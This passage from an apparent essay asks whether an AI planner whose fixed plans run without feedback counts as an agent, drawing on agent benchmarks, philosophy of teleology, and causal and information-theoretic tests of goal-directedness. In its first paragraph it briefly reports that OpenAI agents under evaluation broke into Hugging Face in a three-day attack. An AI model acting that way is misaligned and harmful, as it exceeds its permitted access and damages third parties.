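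In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Still, a 20% correction makes little difference to the roughly ninetyfold rise between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, in an attack that lasted about three days. A fixed plan could not show that persistence, because it ends when its steps run out.

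### Did the loop or the model make the difference?

One interpretation of this history is that the loop creates the agency, since GPT-4 alone could describe a web search but needed a wrapper to run the search and respond to the results. The other is that the loop is trivial and the model supplies the competence. Experiments that change only the model or only the wrapper can help decide between them.

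Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, put four models into the same kind of AutoGPT loop. The models had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop, and buy products that matched a description in a simulated online shop. Their success rates were:

| Model | Household tasks (134) | Shopping tasks (50) |
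|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| Claude | 8.2% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna, an openly available model, failed the shopping tasks because it could not write its replies in the format that the wrapper required. The differences between the other models' shopping results are small, since 24% is 12 purchases and 14% is 7, and Yang and colleagues ran each test once. The gap on the household tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. SWE-bench now takes the same approach to coding, with a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

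The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents across benchmarks, tested the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in two different wrappers on 165 of the GAIA questions. The model scored 49.7% in one and 50.3% in the other, a difference of one question. The best combination of model and wrapper scored 64.8%. AutoGPT had averaged about 5% in 2023, though not on exactly the same questions.

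Wrappers can make a larger difference than this. Willison quotes a report from Anthropic on a research system in which one model directs several others working in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 directing copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the system did 90.2% better on an internal test than Opus 4 alone. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

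Yang and colleagues found that a better wrapper helps only if the model can use it. They modified AutoGPT so that a small model trained on the task suggested actions at each step. GPT-4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48.5% to 51.5%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 7.5% to 3%.

This evidence mostly supports the second reading as an explanation of competence. It cannot settle which part creates the agency, because that depends on how much competence the word requires. By Willison's definition, AutoGPT was already an agent when it spent the night going in circles. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set a higher standard by comparing an agent to an employee or intern. He said that current systems could not do such a job and did not have "enough intelligence". Willison replied that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop already existed.

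The experiments also leave out the most important comparison for open-loop execution, a test of the same model with the same tools but no feedback. All of these wrappers return results to the model, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 74% in mini-SWE-agent doesn't measure how many problems it would have solved if it had to write every command before seeing any output.

### Training inside the loop

Even if the competence is in the model, training in a loop may have helped produce it. Developers now train models on multi-step tasks with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task in a loop and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The mini-SWE-agent page lists researchers who want to do this among its intended users, so developers can use the same hundred lines of code first to train a model and later to run it. Kinniment and colleagues expected something like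 this in 2023, writing that further training of existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if that training did not target the tasks in their tests.

This makes comparisons across the years hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro differs from GPT-4 both in its general training and in how much it has practiced multi-step tasks. METR's time horizons have the same limitation, since they show that models can complete longer tasks but not which part of their training made this possible.

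The comparison by Yang and colleagues is less affected because the original GPT-4 came out before AutoGPT, so OpenAI cannot have trained it on that particular loop. It still completed more than six times as many household tasks as GPT-3.5. A more capable model can evidently make much better use of feedback without having been trained in the same wrapper. But this ability was not enough for GPT-4 to complete METR's harder tasks, and later training may have supplied much of what it lacked.

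Training of this kind also complicates the proposal to use a capable model only as a planner. A model trained in a loop keeps what it learned there, including how to keep going after a failure, even when people use it without the loop. It might also write worse plans than its success as an agent would suggest, because it has practiced reacting to a declined card but has perhaps had very little practice planning for one in advance.

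## Does pursuing a goal require feedback while acting?

AutoGPT and other early wrappers often failed because the model could not recover from unexpected events. Scientists and philosophers had been debating how much such recovery matters since the 1940s, and some held that it is what makes behaviour goal-directed. If they are right, a script that books a hotel after the bank has declined the card for the flight is not pursuing the goal of a trip, even if the planner searched cleverly for a way to reach that goal.

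### A strike too fast to correct

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow opened this debate in 1943 with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which proposed classifying the behaviour of animals and machines by its outward features alone. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. Gunners could not steer a shell after firing it, so they had to make any correction before the shot.

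"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. It divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. A target-seeking torpedo uses such signals. A snake striking at a frog, or a frog at a fly, probably doesn't, because the strike ends before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine set to hit a luminous object also acts without such signals if it is insensitive to light.

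The frog's strike still counts as purposeful in this classification. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, because some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". This is compatible with the frog's strike being purposeful only if the signals can arrive before the movement starts, as they do when the frog sees the fly. Their physiology is more than eighty years old, but the argument depends only on some movements ending before signals could correct them.

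Together, a planner and a script that runs its fixed list of steps resemble the frog, because the planner sees the situation only before the first step. The script alone is more like a gun, which the essay contrasts with the torpedo. People may use a gun for a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works, since anyone can fire it at random. The script would likewise run a random list of steps.

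According to the essay, continuous feedback is more effective, particularly when the goal moves, but it can also make behaviour clumsy. For example, a machine following a light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot again, swinging wider each time until it misses the light altogether. Similar swings make patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, spill a glass of water as they lift it to their mouths. A travel agent program that cancelled and rebooked after every price change might never get anyone onto a plane.

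### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers later tried to say which features of behaviour show that it has a goal. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, builds on the concept of plasticity that the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite set out in 1947. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that a system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it makes compensating adjustments that keep it on course despite outside disturbances. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90% whether a person has just drunk a litre of water or run a race.

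One of the two marks can be present without the other. Let P(s) be the plan the planner writes in the starting situation s, and let d be whatever goes wrong during execution.

- *Plasticity:* for many different values of s, carrying out P(s) reaches the goal.
- *Persistence:* for many different values of d, the system still reaches the goal because it changes what it does in response to d.

Planner and executor together can be highly plastic. If the traveller lives in Leeds instead of London, the planner writes a different list, perhaps with a train to the airport. But the list depends only on s, so the executor carries out the same P(s) whatever d is, and the pair has no persistence once the plan is fixed. The plasticity comes entirely from the planner, since an executor given the London list in Leeds would still run it.

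Some fixed lists of actions still work despite disturbances. A planner might reserve seats on two flights, so that the traveller can still leave if an airline cancels one of them. This isn't persistence in Nagel's sense, because the executor does nothing different when the cancellation comes. The planner has made adjustment unnecessary, but only for this kind of disturbance.

Persistence alone is not enough for a goal either. A marble nudged in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and a pendulum returns to rest, but few people would say that the pendulum seeks rest as a woodpecker seeks grubs, a contrast from Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel therefore also required that the variables controlling the process be independent of one another within their normal range, as Suppes (1980) puts it in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*. In the bowl, the marble's position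 fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary independently. The requirement is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, though Okasha finds it somewhat obscure.

### Could a program be enough?

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held a rival view that is much more favorable to fixed plans. According to Okasha, Mayr considered a process goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint where it stops. A salmon, for example, swims back to the stream where it hatched because it is guided by instructions in its genes and by what it has learned. Mayr accepted that feedback often helps such a process reach its endpoint, but he thought it only improves precision. For him, the essential thing was a program that exists beforehand and starts the process.

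Mayr was writing about organisms, but a written plan is more literally a program than DNA is. If being guided by a program were sufficient, a script running a fixed list could be as goal-directed as a salmon. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that a program controls the reflex, but the reflex has no goal because it lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg still, the reflex doesn't produce a different movement to complete the kick.

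Nagel also objected that people judge whether behaviour has a goal by watching it, without seeing any internal program. Okasha rightly replies that this doesn't count against Mayr, because how people recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. The objection is even weaker for planners, because anyone can read the plan.

Mayr's own condition about endpoints is harder for the trip script to meet. A teleonomic process, his term for a goal-directed one, stops because it has attained its goal, whereas the script stops because it has reached the end of its list. When all goes well, these happen at the same moment, but if the bank declines the card, the script still sends the itinerary and stops without a paid flight. One could reply that the script's goal was only to send an itinerary. It would then satisfy Mayr's condition, but the goal encoded in the program would no longer be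 the one the user gave the planner.

### Guidance that is never used

Many philosophers held that a person's movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. For example, a person flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch controls it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that these philosophers looked for the difference between action and mere movement in what happened beforehand. He described a man at a party who means to spill his drink as a signal for his accomplices to begin a robbery. The prospect makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. His desire and belief cause the spill, but the spill is not an action.

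Frankfurt holds that an action is movement under the agent's guidance, a view that *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* takes up as a rival to causal theories. The agent need not be sophisticated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his example of a spider walking across a table, which directly controls the movements of its legs. If a child moved the legs in the same way by pulling strings, the spider would not be walking.

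Guidance in this sense doesn't require actual correction. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and can do so more or less effectively.

Suppose the trip goes smoothly, so that a fixed list and a replanning system carry out the same five steps in the same order. On Frankfurt's view, only the replanning system's run is guided, because only that system would have responded if the bank had declined the card. Formal tests of agency that use causal graphs try to capture such differences in what would have happened.

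A human supervisor can also provide guidance if she has time. With her finger on a stop key, she can at least end the run. But a computer may finish all five steps before she has judged the first, in which case she can't step in effectively even if she is willing to.

Readiness to intervene also seems too little to make an act someone's own. In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt described a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do something and will force him if Jones shows signs of deciding otherwise. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Frankfurt used the story to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided doing. Di Nucci argues that the story works only if one rejects Frankfurt's later account of action as guidance. Whether or not Di Nucci is right, Black was ready to intervene throughout, yet the deed was Jones's. Similarly, a security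 officer who watches a company's trip-booking scripts and never stops one is not booking the trips herself. The coasting driver differs from her because he is already driving.

### Cancelling the flight

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers the whole physical system rather than guidance or intention. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. His example is a team of people building a house in a sealed chamber that contains everything they need. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push sends it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return.

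Flint also gives a short program that finds the square root of two, about 1.414, by repeatedly subtracting 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from an estimate x. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next adjustment is 0.001 × 12 × 7 = 0.084, which takes x to 2.916, and the following adjustments bring it back towards 1.414. Overwriting a variable would ruin most programs. But Flint overlooks that overwriting this estimate with a negative number sends it to minus the square root of two instead.

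The same experiment works for the trip. The target is any situation in which the traveller has a valid ticket, a hotel room and a correct itinerary. Suppose the airline cancels the flight after the script has paid for it but before the script has booked the hotel. The fixed list carries on, as it did after the declined card, and a script with checks stops, so neither reaches the target. A replanning system can look for another flight, so it can still reach the target.

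The timing of the cancellation also matters. If the airline had cancelled the same flight before the script began, the search in step 1 would have returned a different one, and the fixed list would have worked. The list can therefore handle disturbances that affect only how a step turns out, but it cannot recover from one that undoes a finished step. This fits Flint's remark that systems vary in robustness along a continuous scale. Giving the executor better ways to complete each step makes the pair somewhat more robust without changing the plan.

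Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, so his definition admits much the same case that Nagel took care to exclude. *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the subject, states that no formal definition is generally accepted yet. But the result for the trip doesn't depend on borderline cases like the ball, because after the cancellation a fixed list tends less to return to its target than the ball does.

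### Posting a letter

This seems to imply that acting towards a goal requires the ability to correct mistakes along the way. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explicitly hold that genuinely goal-directed behaviour must compensate for disturbances during execution or switch to another strategy.

The most serious objection to requiring feedback is that people and animals constantly do things they cannot correct. A frog cannot correct its strike at a fly once the strike has begun, but the strike is still the frog's own act. A woman who posts a letter to tell a friend about a wedding can no longer track or redirect it, but if the friend reads it, she has told him. If these are acts, it is hard to see why executing a fixed plan should not be one just because nobody corrects it along the way.

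Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, defines an action as the result of a causal process that adapts its results to what it is practically rational to do. The adapting could happen before the movement begins, for example when the woman looks up her friend's new address. A planner that writes different lists for different situations adapts its results in much the same way, so this definition gives some support to the view that executing a fixed plan can be an action.

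Defenders of persistence can reply that the objection is based on too short a period of time. Arthur Collins argued in a 1984 paper, which Grigore (2022) examines in detail in *Explaining Actions*, that explaining an action by its goal implies that the agent would have compensated if the action had failed. Someone who flips a switch and gets no light tries again or changes the bulb. Similarly, the frog can strike again after a miss, and the woman would add a stamp if the letter were returned for lack of one. Feedback doesn't change the act while it is happening, but the act is part of a longer pursuit in which the agent responds to failure.

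Grigore objects that Collins needs a clearer account of what counts as compensating. In Collins's examples, the outcome stays the same while the circumstances vary, but this can also happen by coincidence, or with a mathematical function that returns the same value for every input. The fixed list, for example, books the hotel whether the flight goes ahead, sells out or disappears from the timetable. The outcome is constant, but the list is not compensating for anything. Compensation requires the system to do something different because the goal is in danger.

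The reply about longer pursuits still holds despite this objection, and it changes where to look for the agent. The strike is the action of the whole frog, which sees the fly beforehand and notices a miss afterwards. Sending the letter is the woman's action, although the postal service also works around many problems on the way, such as a closed road. In the trip example, neither the planner nor the script would do anything about a cancelled flight once the list had run, but the traveller would learn of the cancellation and ask for a new plan.

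Flint doubts that one can always say which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the part pursuing wealth. One can still ask how removing a part would affect the system's ability to recover from failure. If the script were missing, the traveller could carry out the steps herself, and if the planner were missing, she could write a list of steps, though a worse one. But nobody would try again after a failure if she were missing. This is a good reason to regard her as the agent and the planner and script as things she uses, like the postbox.

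A small change to the software can change this answer even if the plans stay the same. Suppose a separate program checks every evening whether the traveller has a valid booking and, if she doesn't, calls the planner and runs the new list. Each list still runs from beginning to end without feedback, but the system will now keep trying to book the trip after the traveller has forgotten about it, or has decided to stay at home and neglected to switch the program off.

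## What do causal tests of agency say about a fixed plan?

Persistence and guidance both depend on what a system would have done if something had gone differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of question into an experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the ideal size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

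### A mouse on the ice

The experiment uses causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. To find the arrows, an experimenter intervenes on a variable, forcing it to take some value, and watches what else changes. For example, turning a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so there is no arrow from the needle to the weather.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal arrows run D → X → U. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a sensible mouse goes right.

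Each of these variables also has a mechanism variable, which is the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the usual place of the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The mouse can't prepare if someone moves the cheese just once, but if someone usually puts it on the left from now on, the mouse can learn this over repeated trials and start going left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

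The timing of a change therefore matters. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their policies, whereas a post-policy intervention comes afterwards, when they can no longer change them.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, feedback during execution is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. The mouse in their example is an agent even though it acts open-loop, observing nothing before it moves and unable to correct its move afterwards. A thermostat reads the temperature all day, but they do not count it as an agent because it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

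### Which variables are decisions?

The procedure first looks for arrows by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two and checking whether the other responds. Whenever it finds an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, it runs two more tests:

1. Cut W off from everything it affects. If the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W, then W matters for its own sake.
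2. Cut V off from everything it affects. If the mechanism of V stops responding, it was responding because of what V brings about.

If both results hold, the procedure labels V a decision and W a utility. In the mouse's case, U affects nothing else, so the first test changes nothing. The mouse stops responding to where the cheese is if its choice no longer affects its own position, so D is a decision and U is a utility. The mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is, but only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the procedure treats position as a means.

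Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under certain assumptions. These include that agents always choose the best policy and never switch between equally good ones without a reason, and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about.

### Two payment cards

Suppose the traveller has a blue card and a green card, and her bank accepts payments from only one of them. Step 3 of the plan has to name a card. Let N be the card named in the plan, C the card the script charges, and T whether the traveller ends up with a paid trip. The causal graph is N → C → T, and the mechanism of T is the bank's rule about which card works.

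The bank normally accepts the blue card. If it switches to the green card before planning and someone tells the planner, the planner writes "pay with the green card". If the bank switches after planning, the plan still specifies the blue card and the payment fails.

A change in the bank's rule thus changes how the planner fills in N. A good planner would have no reason to respond to the bank's rule if the script ignored the list and always charged a company account. N is therefore a decision and T a utility. C is neither, because its mechanism, the script's rule of charging whichever card the list names, stays the same whatever the bank does.

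| System | Bank switches before planning and the planner knows | Bank switches after planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Names the green card | Has already finished | Agent, if something carries out its lists |
| Stored list | Does not exist yet | Still names the blue card | Not an agent |
| Script | Charges the card on the list | Charges the card on the list | Not an agent |
| Planner and script | Pay with the green card | Try the blue card and fail | Agent until planning ends |
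| Planner, script and traveller | Pay with the green card | Pay with the green card once she asks for a new list | Agent throughout, if she would ask |

By definition, no agent can adapt its policy to an intervention made after the policy is set, so the planner and script do not fail the test merely because they cannot respond to the later switch. A fixed plan is unusual in that the time for adapting ends at a known moment, when the planner returns the list.

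Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict on systems trained by reinforcement learning. They consider the training process an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't consider the finished policy an agent, because it no longer changes, even though it may observe the world at every step. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The script with its stored list gets all of its goal-directedness from the planner.

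The last row depends on what the traveller would do. If she reads the bank's messages and would request a new list, the whole system adapts overnight. But a company might run the same stored list every month for years after cancelling its subscription to the planner. If no employee would edit the list, the company's booking system responds to a change at the bank no better than the thermostat responds to the rewired heater.

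The procedure can also miscount the agents in that row, because it groups decisions that serve the same utility. It would treat the traveller and the planner as one agent if both aim at a paid trip. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, using the example of a human and a robot that share a goal.

### Moving the boundary

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its readings. If the graph includes all three, the procedure labels drawing the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, it labels the thermometer as the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.

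The written plan resembles the blueprint. An auditor who sees only card charges and completed trips would leave N out of the graph. She would find that the card charged, C, changes when the bank announces a switch early enough, so she would classify C as a decision. Both graphs are accurate, but hers includes the planner in the mechanism of C.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Each condition depends on a prior choice. For example, the boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the "goal" of setting it to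 20 degrees.

Adaptation is the most important condition for comparing the script with a replanning system. Suppose the replanning system tries the green card after the bank declines the blue one. One observer might say it adapted, because it changed what it was doing. Another might say it followed one unchanging rule, because the same history would always lead it to try the green card. Abel and colleagues allow both descriptions, but the script, once written, does not adapt under either.

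The boundary between agent and environment can even be reversed. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent much as Russell and Norvig do, as a function that produces the next action. It defines an environment as a function that produces the next observation. Swapping the names of actions and observations therefore swaps the agent and the environment. By this definition, the bank's payment system is as much an agent as the script that sends it requests.

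Abel and colleagues argue their case philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far for practical purposes. A traveller who wants to know what will happen if the bank changes its rule tonight should draw the boundary around whatever will be running tonight. An experiment can then answer her question.

### A score for goal-directedness

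Kenton and colleagues' procedure says only that something is or isn't an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random:

```
MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ]
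```

Here π is the system's actual policy, D ranges over its decisions, and n_D is the number of options at each decision. Each π* is a model of a system pursuing the utility with some degree of success, and is as random as possible given that success. The formula uses the best-fitting model, so an incompetent system can still get a positive score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does so, it scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

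For a single decision made without observations, the models take the form π*(d) = exp(β·E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′]), where a larger β puts more probability on options with higher expected utility. A fixed list always gives the same option. If m of the n options tie for best and the list gives one of them, the model's probability for that option approaches 1/m as β grows and never exceeds it. The score is therefore log(1/m) − log(1/n) = log(n/m).

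Choosing without knowing which option will work that day does not lower the score, as long as one option is better on average. If the blue card works on 90% of days and the green card on the rest, a list that always picks the blue card scores log 2, the same as the mouse that always finds its cheese. If each card works half the time, the options tie and the list scores 0.

Ignoring an available observation does lower the score. Suppose the bank posts a notice each morning showing which card works, and the list names the blue card regardless. The best-fitting model follows the notice 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + log 2, or about 0.37. A system that always follows the notice scores 0.69. The list's score falls by almost half when the modeller counts the notice as something the system observes, even though the list itself hasn't changed.

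A list that always names the card that usually fails also scores 0.69, because a system that reliably does badly is as predictable as one that reliably does well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making such scores negative. They also prove that a system scores 0 with respect to anything it cannot affect. A trip planner therefore has no measurable goal-directedness towards trips unless someone carries out its lists. Scoring the planner on its own text would not help, since any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score with respect to that output.

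On a small simulated grid where the wind sometimes blows the system off course, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when two to four squares did. This fits the log(n/m) result, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

A MEG score also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. In a month when the blue card always works, a fixed list and a replanning system make the same payments and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix this, and doing so would bring MEG closer to Kenton and colleagues' test.

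### Judging by behaviour alone

An earlier proposal, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), uses no interventions. It compares describing a system as a device, with a rule from inputs to outputs, and describing it as an agent, with a goal. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d), where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions assign to the observed behaviour.

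By this standard a falling stone is a device, and a thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are equally simple. They think the agent description strongly suits the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, even when the network only reacts to the board. The network's weights form a long and apparently arbitrary list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. Kenton and colleagues would not normally count the same frozen network as an agent when it is considered apart from its training process. A long, clever plan could produce a similar disagreement, because the traveller's goal may predict the script's behaviour better than any simple rule does.

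The declined card could let Orseau and colleagues' observer distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the agent description gives a 95% chance that the system will try another payment and a 5% chance that it will book the hotel, while the device description gives a 100% chance that it will book the hotel. When the script books the hotel, the observer's probability that the system is an agent falls from 50% to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. If the payment had gone through, both descriptions would have predicted the hotel booking, so the booking would not have helped the observer choose between them.

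Kenton and colleagues make the related objection that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Such a method also works poorly on very simple choices, which leave little for a goal to explain. But their own test requires an experimenter who can change the world and tell the system about the change, whereas an observer can apply Orseau and colleagues' method to a record of past behaviour.

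### Testing a language model

The full causal procedure would take a very large number of runs on a real system. The trip example has three variables and three mechanisms. Even if each could take only two values, the search for arrows could require 480 comparisons, and each comparison needs enough runs to estimate a probability. With twenty variables and twenty mechanisms, the search could require more than 400 trillion comparisons. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster search methods exist, and someone interested in one planner can test a single arrow instead.

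An experimenter can test a single arrow with a language model by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the bank now accepts only the green card, but the result can be misleading. A weak model might overlook the sentence and so look less like an agent than it is. A model might also write "green card" only because the prompt mentions it. To check for this, the experimenter can add that the script will charge a company account no matter what the list says. If the model still switches cards, its first switch was poor evidence that it was trying to get the payment through.

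MacDermott and colleagues raise the deeper objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can contain an agent when someone draws it with mechanism variables and none when someone draws it without them. With a language model, the added sentence could count as either a change in the world that the planner is told about or another input to a network whose weights stay the same. On the second reading, only the training process adapts, and the planner no longer counts as an agent in the table. The first reading suits this comparison better because the policy in question is the list, which the planner writes anew for each prompt.

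In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate inability from lack of effort. They first measured how well each model did the parts of a task, then calculated how well it should do on the whole. Their score is (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀), where R is the model's result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. For example, a model scores 0.6 if it earns 16 points on a task where acting at random earns 10 and fully using its abilities would earn 20.

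In one task, a model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height and state its answer. In another, it also had to build the towers step by step, while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The first task needs only a plan, while the second also needs closed-loop execution. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, so models that used their abilities well in planning tended to do so in execution too. Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when they had to find the blocks' heights.

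Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but could not test them systematically because the models often made up the environment's responses. The original BabyAGI had a similar weakness.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's environment with attempts to read information about its goal from its internal activations. The agent handled changes well when they left the task equally difficult, but it was also sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. This kind of mistake could lead a model to write "green card" without a good reason.

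Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such experiment can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as a bank's fraud detection might respond to a script's payments. Another is that behaviour often fits many goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat.

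This second problem is especially serious for a fixed plan. If the plan books a cheap morning flight, the goal could be a cheap trip, a morning arrival or both, and executing the plan won't show which. If the flight sells out, a replanning system must choose between an expensive morning flight and a cheap evening one, and its choice gives more evidence of the goal. An experimenter can learn the same thing about the planner by telling it beforehand that the cheap morning flight has sold out and reading the new plan.

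## How much does an executor lose by not looking?

An executor that ignores results needs every step to work the first time. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the whole plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77% for the five-step trip and 36% for twenty steps.

If the executor checks each step and retries a failed step once, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. All twenty steps then succeed with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%, and the retries add only about one attempt to an average run.

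The improvement from 36% to 95% depends heavily on how well the check and the retry work. If the check misses half of the failures, the 95% drops to 59%. If instead the second attempt works only half the time, because the cause of the first failure often remains, it drops to 60%. A failed step must also leave things as they were, as a declined card does but a dropped glass doesn't. And the check must not report a successful step as failed, or the executor may pay for the same flight twice.

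The 36% figure also assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose instead that every failure has the same cause, such as an internet connection that is down on one day in twenty. The list would then work on 95% of days regardless of its length, and retrying a failed step a second later wouldn't help.

An executor can get the benefit of retries without looking by carrying out every step twice. If a second attempt does no harm, twenty steps again succeed about 95% of the time, but this takes forty attempts instead of about twenty-one. Repeating a step would be fine for sending an itinerary but not for paying. In this example, feedback is useful mainly because it shows when a second attempt is unnecessary.

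### When looking is worth nothing

The value of feedback is the difference in performance between the best closed-loop policy and the best fixed list of actions. In a standard formulation, used in Dimitri Bertsekas's 2015 dynamic programming slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the state changes according to xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where xₖ is the state at stage k, uₖ is the action and wₖ is a random disturbance. Closed-loop optimisation minimises expected total cost over policies uₖ = μₖ(xₖ), while open-loop optimisation, which Carpentier covers in slides for another course, minimises it over fixed actions.

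A fixed list of actions is a special case of a policy, so the best policy does at least as well as the best list. If the starting state and all the disturbances are known in advance, the two do equally well. You can then compute the policy's first action μ₀(x₀), the state x₁ it leads to, the next action μ₁(x₁), and so on. Writing these actions down gives a list that passes through the same states and performs as well as the policy.

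Feedback is valuable only if it could change what to do next, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it valuable. Suppose a traveller knows only that a hotel room costs between 90 and 110 euros. Checking the price first can improve her decision if she would rather stay with a friend when the room costs more than 100 euros, but not if she would take the room at any price in that range.

### Two doors

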